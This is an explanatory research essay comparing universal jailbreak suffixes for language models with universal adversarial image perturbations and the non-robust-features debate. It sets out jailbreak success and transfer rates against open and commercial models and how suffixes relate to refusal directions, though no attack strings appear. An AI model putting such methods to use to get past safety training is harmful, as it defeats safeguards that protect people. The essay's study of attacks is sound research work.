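# Do universal jailbreaks exploit the same non-robust features as universal image perturbations?

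## What are universal perturbations, universal jailbreaks and non-robust features?

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel most pictures when added to them. A universal jailbreak is a single piece of text or strategy that gets a language model to answer many different requests it would normally refuse. In both cases, the attacker prepares the attack once and reuses it without looking at the particular picture or request.

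A well-known explanation of why small changes can mislead image classifiers comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that classifiers learn "non-robust features", which are patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse, and that separately trained classifiers learn many of the same ones. If this is right, the weakness lies partly in the data, and a new network trained on the same data will tend to have it too. Whether universal perturbations fit this account is a further question, and so is whether universal jailbreaks do. If universal jailbreaks do fit it, much of what researchers have learned about defending image classifiers might also apply to language models.

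### Universal perturbations

An image classifier is a function C that takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a label. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one image, chosen to make C err on that image, so an attacker has to compute a new one for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single vector δ that meets two conditions for images in general:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

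C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for most images x

The first condition keeps the change small. The norm ‖δ‖ measures its size, usually as either the largest change to any one pixel value or the Euclidean length of the vector. The second condition concerns the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no natural cutoff for this rate, so how high it must be for a perturbation to count as universal is a matter of convention. The paper uses a targeted variant, in which δ has to push images towards one chosen label t, and measures the attack success rate as the probability that C(x + δ) = t.

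Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such vectors exist for the leading networks of the time. For each of six networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, they computed a perturbation from 10,000 training images. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 10, while the largest value in a typical image is about 250. When they added the perturbations to 50,000 images not used to compute them, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F.

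On a third network, CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 changed the label of 85% of images, while a random vector of the same length changed only 10%, so size alone does not explain the effect. The attacker also needs little data. Using only 500 images, fewer than one per class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation that fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

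The perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were computed for, though less often. Across the thirty pairings of different networks, the fooling rate ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. Some of the highest rates, around 73%, were between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are two depths of the same design. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment varied the architecture but not the training data.

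Newer image models have the same weakness. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP encoders, which learn from pairs of images and captions and process the images in many models that handle both images and text. They computed single perturbations that changed no pixel by more than 12/255 of its range, yet misled encoders that weren't used to compute them. The same perturbation worked across datasets and on classification, captioning and answering questions about an image.

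### Universal jailbreaks

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for each possible next token. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Later training turns it into an assistant. Part of that training, called safety fine-tuning, teaches it to refuse harmful requests, typically by opening its reply with an apology or a statement that it cannot help.

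Before the model receives a user's message, software wraps the message in a chat template, which is fixed text and markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. The user controls only the text inside that turn. A suffix here means a string, found by an algorithm and mostly gibberish to a human reader, that the attacker places after the request at the end of the user's turn.

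Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found suffixes that each worked on many requests, as reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They fitted one suffix to 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. With Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations, it succeeded on 100% of the original requests and 98% of the new ones. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, the rates were 88% and 84%.

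Zou and colleagues then sent commercial models 388 requests, along with suffixes they had fitted only to open models (Vicuna and the Guanaco family).

| Model | Request alone | Request with one suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
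| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

A universal jailbreak is one fixed text, so the middle column is the relevant one. The figures in the last column, which people usually repeat, count a request as answered if any suffix from a small collection worked on it. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

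These experiments measured both universality and transfer. Universality is the success of one attack across many inputs to the same model, as with the 98% on Vicuna-7B. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was found on, as with the 47.4% on GPT-3.5. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. In the title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, for example, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use "universal" to mean transferable. They tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that success on one model was a poor guide to success on another. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat failed on the 13-billion version, and the reverse failed too. But most of the suffixes they built on models with only supervised safety fine-tuning (training on example answers, with no preference-based stage) worked on new requests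 from five different collections, so those suffixes were universal in the sense used here, although they transferred badly.

Meade and colleagues reproduced some of Zou and colleagues' findings, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. When they built three suffixes jointly on both sizes of Llama-2-Chat, two drew no harmful answers from either model. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests and judged replies with a separate model, whereas Zou and colleagues looked for set phrases. Even so, highly universal suffixes do exist for some models, though whether an attacker can reliably find one depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model.

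Suffixes are only one way to build a universal jailbreak, and developers have made universal jailbreaks in general harder to find. Computer Weekly reported that the time testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, but also describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested up to late 2025. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood its testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each been jailbroken for less than $300. Because jailbreaks now differ so much in seriousness, the Frontier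 Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has proposed a common scale that would grade them by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. "How furry is this image?" could be a feature, and so could some weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. Writing E for the average over the data, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

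E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change that an adversary may make to each input:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, for example all perturbations with norm at most ε. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. It helps prediction on ordinary data, but an adversary can make it misleading with a permitted change.

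An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and brittle. Suppose every image has one spot and 10,000 background pixels. The spot's brightness is 2y plus random noise with standard deviation 1, so it is a strong clue to the label. Each background pixel has brightness 0.02y plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. A single background pixel is almost useless as a clue, but the sum of all 10,000, divided by 100, is also 2y plus noise with standard deviation 1. After scaling, the spot and the background sum are equally useful, each with E[y · f(x)] = 2/√5, or about 0.89.

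Now suppose an adversary can change every pixel by at most 0.05, a twentieth of the noise. The spot feature falls only to about 0.87. The background sum falls much further, because 10,000 small changes in the same direction add up to 500, or 5 after the division by 100. This outweighs the clue, which contributed only 2, so the scaled feature drops from 0.89 to about −1.34 and points to the wrong label.

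A classifier that uses only the spot is right on 97.7% of unaltered images. One that adds the clue from the background is right on 99.8%, so training only for accuracy will produce a classifier that uses both. That classifier is right about 23% of the time under attack. The background does carry information about the label, so the training has not failed in the usual sense.

In this example, the non-robust feature also yields a universal perturbation. Because the feature is a plain sum, darkening every pixel by 0.05 pushes any image from +1 towards −1. In a deep network, the change that best reverses a feature may differ from one image to the next. A perturbation that has to stay the same for all images may reverse only some of the features that a tailored one can, or may work through something other than these features. The account of Ilyas and colleagues therefore does not automatically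 cover universal perturbations. They also say that adversarial vulnerability can have causes other than non-robust features.

### Three versions of the question

The idea that one explanation might cover both attacks dates back to the paper that introduced the suffixes. Discussing earlier theories, Zou and colleagues wrote that non-robust features could explain transfer "and perhaps also in some cases universality", but they did not test this.

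Universal jailbreaks and universal image perturbations cannot exploit literally the same features, because pixels vary continuously and tokens are discrete symbols. The idea of a small change does not carry over directly to text either. Changing a pixel by a few brightness levels is invisible, but a reader can nearly always see that a token has been replaced, as Zou and colleagues note. Their attack instead adds a suffix that leaves the request itself intact, and no added text ought to turn a harmful request into one that the model should answer. We can therefore keep the definition of a non-robust feature and let Δ(x) be the set of texts that an attacker may append. The title question then becomes a comparison of mechanisms, which has three parts.

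**Do both attacks use the same kind of feature?** On this reading, the attacks are alike if each exploits something that is predictive in ordinary data and brittle under attack. A successful attack already shows brittleness, so the evidence has to concern prediction. For images, the learnability test provides this evidence directly. Researchers train a new model on attacked images labelled with the attack's target, then test it on clean images with their true labels. If it does well, the perturbations must have contained patterns that help with the real task. For jailbreaks, the corresponding evidence would be that a suffix contains or imitates some pattern that goes with compliant answers in the model's ordinary training data. A suffix that worked only through a quirk of one network, and matched nothing in the data, would be evidence that the attacks differ.

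A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label, and a universal perturbation is one fixed shift that carries most images over a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a partial explanation of how this is possible. For each of many images, they found the smallest perturbation that changed the label, which is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. These vectors lay mostly within a subspace of far fewer dimensions than the space of images. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as a random one that changes as many labels. They estimated that a random perturbation needs a length of roughly 20,000 to change the labels of most images, ten times the length they allowed. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with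 10% for a random vector from the full space.

The shared structure spans more than one direction. Five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet were almost perpendicular to one another, though they looked similar. They also tended to send images to a few dominant labels, which suggests how one perturbation can change the labels of so many images. A push towards one label can change only the images that don't already have it, and with 1,000 classes instead of two, that is nearly every image.

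Refusal resembles the two-class case, but it is easier to attack because the requests that matter to a jailbreaker all start on the same side, among those the model refuses. A single shift towards answering could in principle be enough for all of them, so universality alone is weak evidence that the two attacks have anything deeper in common. Better evidence would come from the model's representations, the vectors of internal activations that encode an input at each layer. If the attacks share a geometry, a suffix should move the representations of many different requests by roughly the same vector, and that vector should point against the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests that controls whether the model refuses. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found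 that some suffixes are much more universal than others, which a good geometric account should also explain. Even a shared geometry would not settle whether the attacks exploit the same kind of features, because a direction can move inputs across a boundary without predicting anything in the data.

**Do both attacks transfer for the same reason?** Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer between image classifiers to shared non-robust features. In their account, two networks that learn from similar data learn similar brittle patterns, so an attack on those patterns works on both. Park and colleagues therefore treat transfer as a proxy for shared features, but the proxy is imperfect. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same function using different internal representations. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly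 between them because their outputs agree on every input. Such transfer shows that the two models behave alike, but not which patterns in the data made them do so. The early suffix results also have a more mundane possible explanation. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why suffixes from Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5.

To support the idea that universal jailbreaks and universal image perturbations transfer for the same reason, an experiment would have to show that, in both text and images, attacks transfer better between models that have learned more of the same brittle patterns. This would have to hold between models where neither has learned from the other's output. The experiment would also have to explain why some attacks fail to transfer. Meade and colleagues could not get suffixes to transfer between the two sizes of Llama-2-Chat,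 even though both come from the same developer and model family, where shared features should be easiest to find.

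## Are adversarial images made of features or of bugs?

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations exploit features that are predictive but brittle. Many researchers had suspected that perturbations instead exploit faults in the network, such as overfitting, where a network learns patterns in its training images that do not hold for new ones. If they were right, the patterns in a perturbation would have no bearing on the real task, and a better-trained network should not be vulnerable. In the debate that followed the 2019 paper, researchers called such faults "bugs". The evidence for features came from two experiments that changed the training images but not the training method.

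### A training set without brittle features

If brittle features in the data cause the vulnerability, a network trained normally on images without them should be robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they filtered them out using an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on attacks generated against it as it learns. This training makes a network less likely to rely on anything those attacks can reverse.

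They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last layer before the output represented it the same way as the first. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. The adjusted image now contained what the robust network relied on to recognize the first image, while everything else in it came from an unrelated picture and had no link to the label. The table shows how often new networks classified test images correctly, with and without perturbations of a given Euclidean length.

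| Training | Clean images | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last row is a control. It shows that the filtering procedure does not produce robustness by itself, so the gain in the third row must come from what the robust network kept and left out.

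Later tests found that networks trained on the filtered images were less robust than the first tests had suggested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used a stronger set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, and the network was right only 12.4% of the time. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, allowed changes of 8/255 and measured 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They concluded that ordinary training had still found brittle features in the filtered images. In their explanation, a dataset does not determine which features a network learns, because one network can build a brittle feature from the same pixels that another uses for a robust one. The experiment therefore shows that changing the training data changes a network's vulnerability,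 but it doesn't show that filtering the data can remove that vulnerability.

### The learnability test

The second experiment, the learnability test, gives more direct evidence about what a perturbation contains. A new network learns only from attacked images, each labelled with the attack's target. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target label for each training image, then added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict that label. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

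With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With shifted targets, where every image of one class gets the label of the next class in the list, it classified 43.7% correctly. Random guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted targets.

This works because each image contains more than one kind of evidence about its class, and the attack reverses only the brittle kind. In the invented example of the spot and the background pixels, the attack leaves the spot at about 2y but moves the background sum from 2y to −3y. If each attacked image then gets the opposite label, t = −y, the background sum is 3t and the spot is about −2t. A classifier trained on these images learns to follow the background and to treat the spot as evidence for the opposite class. On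 clean images it still misinterprets the spot, but the background outweighs that error, and the classifier is right about 72% of the time. A classifier that had learned from the spot alone would be right about 2% of the time.

Because the shifted targets set the visible features against the brittle ones, Ilyas and colleagues could check which had more influence. The new network's answers matched the true labels of clean images 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned mainly from the brittle features. When they made the collection by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, the new network matched the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted ones 65.5% of the time, because perturbations made against a network with few brittle features gave it little to learn from.

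Ilyas and colleagues inferred that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features. To test this, they made a shifted-label collection by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained five architectures on it. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from the collection. Five architectures are a small sample, but this is the result we would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

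### Perturbations that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies. The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built perturbations that fool one network but leave the answers of ten others, trained from different random starting points, unchanged. They also failed on freshly trained networks. Nakkiran then repeated the learnability test with shifted targets. These are the results when no pixel may change by more than 8/255:

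| Measure | Ordinary perturbations | Non-transferring perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the network attacked | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring perturbations almost always succeed on the network they were made for, but a network trained on them learns nothing useful about the true classes. It learns the shift instead, as one would expect if it could learn only from the visible content of each image. Nakkiran concluded that bugs are abundant, and that standard attacks find features because of the way they search.

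The table also shows that, even with ordinary perturbations, Nakkiran's new network agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the true ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. When Nakkiran instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbations, the network agreed with the true labels more often, at 33.2% against 27.3%. A network can learn the brittle features in each case, but whether they outweigh the visible ones depends on the set-up.

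Nakkiran added an artificial task whose data contain no brittle features in any reasonable sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the weakness here comes entirely from overfitting.

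In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that useful brittle features also exist, so networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were removed. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and features, because networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that did not transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learnability against transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend line.

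These perturbations may also strengthen the features of the original class, to keep the other networks' answers unchanged. With shifted targets, that strengthening alone would push a new network towards the shifted labels. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, where the original class gives almost no clue to the assigned label. The new network classified 11.3% of clean images correctly, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. This suggests that the perturbations did leave out the target's features.

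Nakkiran also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Any robust feature can be made to meet it by adding a meaningless term that is negligible on natural images but that a tiny change can make large. The sum still predicts the label, but it is now brittle. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition permits such hybrids, but pointed out that the learnability test rules them out. An attack on a hybrid reverses only the meaningless term, so a network trained with shifted labels would connect the real part to the wrong class and fail on clean images. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence than meeting the definition.

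### Leaked features and learning from errors

A different worry about the random targets is that a perturbation towards "cat" might faintly strengthen robust, visible cat features as well as brittle ones, and a new network could learn from the robust ones. In the invented example, suppose an attack towards a random target t also moves the spot by 0.05 towards t. With enough training images, a classifier that can use only the spot will learn this faint link and be right on 97.7% of clean images without using any brittle feature.

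Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a classifier on only ten provably robust features. With random targets, it correctly classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so leakage could account for a fair part of the original 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure comes from the nine-class ImageNet experiment.) This is only a lower bound on leakage, since a more complex classifier might extract more. With shifted targets, accuracy was 6.8%, below chance. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted version to address leakage, and Goh agreed that it provides stronger evidence.

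In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five collections of medical images and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. On images of tissue samples, the new network reached 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%. This extends the result beyond everyday photographs, but the targets were random, so some of the accuracy may come from leakage.

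Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another experiment, a network that could read handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels then read real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace interpreted these results and the original experiment as a form of distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one from its answers, even when those answers are wrong.

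Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network can learn the same association from that mistake, and the association will help it recognize real frogs. This works only if the old network's associations hold for new images. They added that distillation alone cannot explain why Nakkiran's collection failed, because a trained network supplied the labels there too.

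That last point seems to rule out distillation as a complete explanation, but Wallace's experiments do limit what the learnability test can prove. Perturbations that pass the test carry a pattern that the attacked network had learned and that holds for new images, but that pattern might not be useful to every other way of learning from the same data.

### Features that only some learners use

Li and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary supervised learning, in which the network learns from labels, with three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning (matching altered versions of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). They used each method to train networks on images filtered by Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to contain only robust or only brittle features. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's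 representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches on natural images.

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 on this measure with every learning method. Brittle features did well under supervised learning but scored as low as 0.307 with other methods. Guessing would score somewhat above 0.1. The pattern also held in the other direction. When Li and colleagues extracted brittle features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them classified 60.0% of images correctly, but a supervised one only 18.7%. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

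They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not "real" features. This conclusion depends on a stricter standard than the original one, since a pattern can predict the label in the data even if some learning methods don't use it. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed in 2019 that some brittle features might be learnable only by certain architectures. Still, the finding weakens the idea that a shared dataset is enough for two networks to share brittle features, because their training objectives matter too. Most language models share a pretraining objective, so this barrier to transfer should be lower for them.

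### How much of each?

By 2019 both sides accepted that features and bugs exist, but nobody had measured how common each is in ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to do so. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and data but different random starting points, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. If a perturbation changes a feature that all such networks learn, this average should change as well. If it exploits a quirk of one network, the average should hardly move. Writing F for the average output and JS for the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the score is

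JS(F(x), F(x + δ)) / (average JS between clean images of the original class and of the target class)

A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the average output as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 indicates a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10.

| Training of the attacked network | Largest pixel change | Accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
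|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Small perturbations against ordinary networks work mostly through bugs, but at 8/255, a common size in research, nearly all work through features. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature, and that standard attacks mostly use features once the size limit allows it. The shares depend on the cutoff, and with a stricter one of 0.01, only 23.1% of the smallest attacks count as bugs. There is probably no sharp boundary between the two categories.

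The score itself measures transfer, so using it alone to prove that transfer reveals features would be circular. Two other results support that claim. Crawford and colleagues applied slight random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95.1% of the time, while perturbations built not to transfer kept it only 3.9%, and most of those images went back to their true label.

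They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but didn't change the average size of the perturbation needed to reverse a feature. Adversarial training made that perturbation about four times as large. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore reduced one weakness but not the other, which is good evidence that the two are distinct, at least in the small image networks tested.

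### Other accounts of the same weakness

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric account of adversarial images, based on the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but natural images of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions. For an ordinary network, the region assigned to a class extends along about 3,060 dimensions and includes images that people see as noise. A region that fills so much of the space lies close to every image. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to a region of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions includes the term (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, this term falls from about 500 to zero as d increases from 0 to D. Across 18 networks, those whose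 regions had fewer dimensions were more robust, as expected under this account.

Ilyas and colleagues objected that earlier high-dimensional theories could not explain why some networks trained on the same data are fairly robust. The newer account avoids this objection because the number of dimensions is a property of the network. But closeness explains only why a small step can reach the target class, not why a new network can learn to recognise the class from that step. It therefore seems to complement the feature account more than replace it.

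Brittle features also affect images that nobody has attacked. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that 4.3% to 5.0% of the images in ImageNet's validation set fool an ordinary network but not a comparable adversarially trained one. For one pair of networks, removing fine detail from these images corrected the ordinary network's answer in 31.8% of cases. Some of these corrections may only reflect borderline images, where almost any alteration can change the answer. Still, the result fits the original definition of these features, since a feature that predicts the label on average can point to the wrong label for a particular image.

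When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail onto other images, the wrong label transferred with it only 0.17% of the time. These naturally occurring cues depend on the image around them, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on almost any image.

### Transfer as a marker of features

The image experiments support the claim that non-robust features explain part of adversarial vulnerability, and probably most of it for standard attacks of the usual size on ordinary networks. Bugs account for much of the rest. Transfer between networks is the best available sign that features explain a perturbation, because new networks trained on perturbations that do not transfer have repeatedly learned nothing from them.

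Transfer is an imperfect marker of non-robust features. Li and colleagues' results show that an attack on such a feature may fail on a network trained by another method. An attack may also transfer because it disturbs robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made against adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made against ordinary ones, apparently because they disrupt meaningful parts of objects that many networks use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers have sensitivities with near-zero similarity and that attacks transfer weakly between them, while adversarially trained classifiers have clearly similar sensitivities and stronger transfer. The weak transfer between ordinary classifiers is hard to reconcile with the 52.1% transfer that Nakkiran measured between ordinary networks,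 although those networks all had the same architecture.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on how the two networks were built and trained. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that one attack's transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same underlying architecture, while another's depended more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. Transfer is therefore most informative between networks that were trained separately but in similar ways, and the learnability test is still needed to show that what they share helps with the real task.

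## Do universal image perturbations use non-robust features?

Most of the experiments described so far used perturbations made for a single image, so they don't show how far universal perturbations use the same non-robust features. Park and colleagues ran the learnability test on universal perturbations and found that these contain non-robust features, but much less useful signal than single-image perturbations.

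### The test on universal perturbations

Park and colleagues used a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as dog, bird, car and fungus, each combining six of the original classes. They attacked a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network that classified 95.7% of clean images correctly. They optimised universal and single-image perturbations with the same method and aimed each one at a chosen class, so the main difference was whether a perturbation had to work on many images or just one.

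For the learnability test, they chose targets at random and trained new networks on the attacked images. Universal perturbations fail on some images, so they kept only the successes and shrank the comparison set to the same size. They repeated the test with a limit on the change to each pixel, and on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of clean images the new networks classified correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

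| Images and size limit | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, 8/255 per pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

A score of 23.2% is above chance but low, since a ResNet-18 whose features stay at their random initial values can exceed 30%.

Goh's worry about leakage is more serious when scores are this low, because faintly strengthened visible features might account for all of the signal. Park and colleagues checked this in three ways, the first two using the perturbations limited to 8/255. When they shifted the targets so that the visible content pointed to the wrong class, the new network still reached 19.1%. They also trained simple classifiers on features from existing networks, which reached 22.3% with features from an adversarially trained network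 and 35.0% with features from an ordinary network other than the one attacked. Leakage could therefore account for a good part of the 26.5%, but the result with shifted targets is hard to explain without brittle features.

Finally, they tested a universal perturbation at increasing strengths. Ordinary networks chose the target class more often as the perturbation grew, but an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. If the perturbation had worked mainly through robust features, the adversarially trained network should eventually have responded too.

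### What happens as more images share a perturbation

Park and colleagues also varied the number of images that each perturbation had to serve.

| Images sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network's accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

(The last figure is below 23.2% probably because they used one fixed training set-up here, instead of picking the best of several.)

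Sharing a perturbation between images seems to change which patterns it contains, and not just how strong they are. A new network scored 76.6% when trained on images with separate perturbations of length 3, but 57.1% when every two images shared a perturbation of length 6. If sharing only divided the perturbation's permitted size between the images, the two scores should have been about the same.

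Making the images more alike helped very little. Accuracy was 23.9% when each perturbation had to work only on images from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when it had to work only on images from one of the original ImageNet classes, such as a type of terrier.

### Weak signal or little variety?

The low scores may have another cause. A network trained on ordinary perturbations gets a different pattern with every image, so it has to learn what the patterns for one class have in common. A network trained on universal perturbations gets the same few patterns repeatedly, so it could memorise them without learning anything that helps it recognise a real bird.

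This concern is reasonable because Park and colleagues reused each universal perturbation on a whole batch of images to save computing time. Using more distinct perturbations raised accuracy only marginally, but universal perturbations for the same class tend to look alike, so the extra ones may have added little variety. Park and colleagues also tried penalising perturbations that produced similar representations, but this mostly rearranged the same patterns. Targeting individual kinds of bird produced more variety, such as the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich. They report that increasing the visual variety had only a limited effect on accuracy.

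The results for shared perturbations also support this. Using each perturbation on eight images instead of two should cut the number of distinct perturbations to a quarter, yet accuracy hardly changes. Lack of variety may lower the scores somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

Weak signal and little variety may also be compatible explanations. If only a few patterns can push every image towards "bird", universal perturbations will inevitably lack variety, and a new network will learn little from them for the same reason. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their universal perturbations as diverse because they were almost perpendicular to one another, but Park and colleagues suspect that different universal perturbations are very similar in content. Two perturbations can be perpendicular even if they contain the same pattern, because the pattern can be in a different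 part of the image in each.

### Patterns that people can recognise

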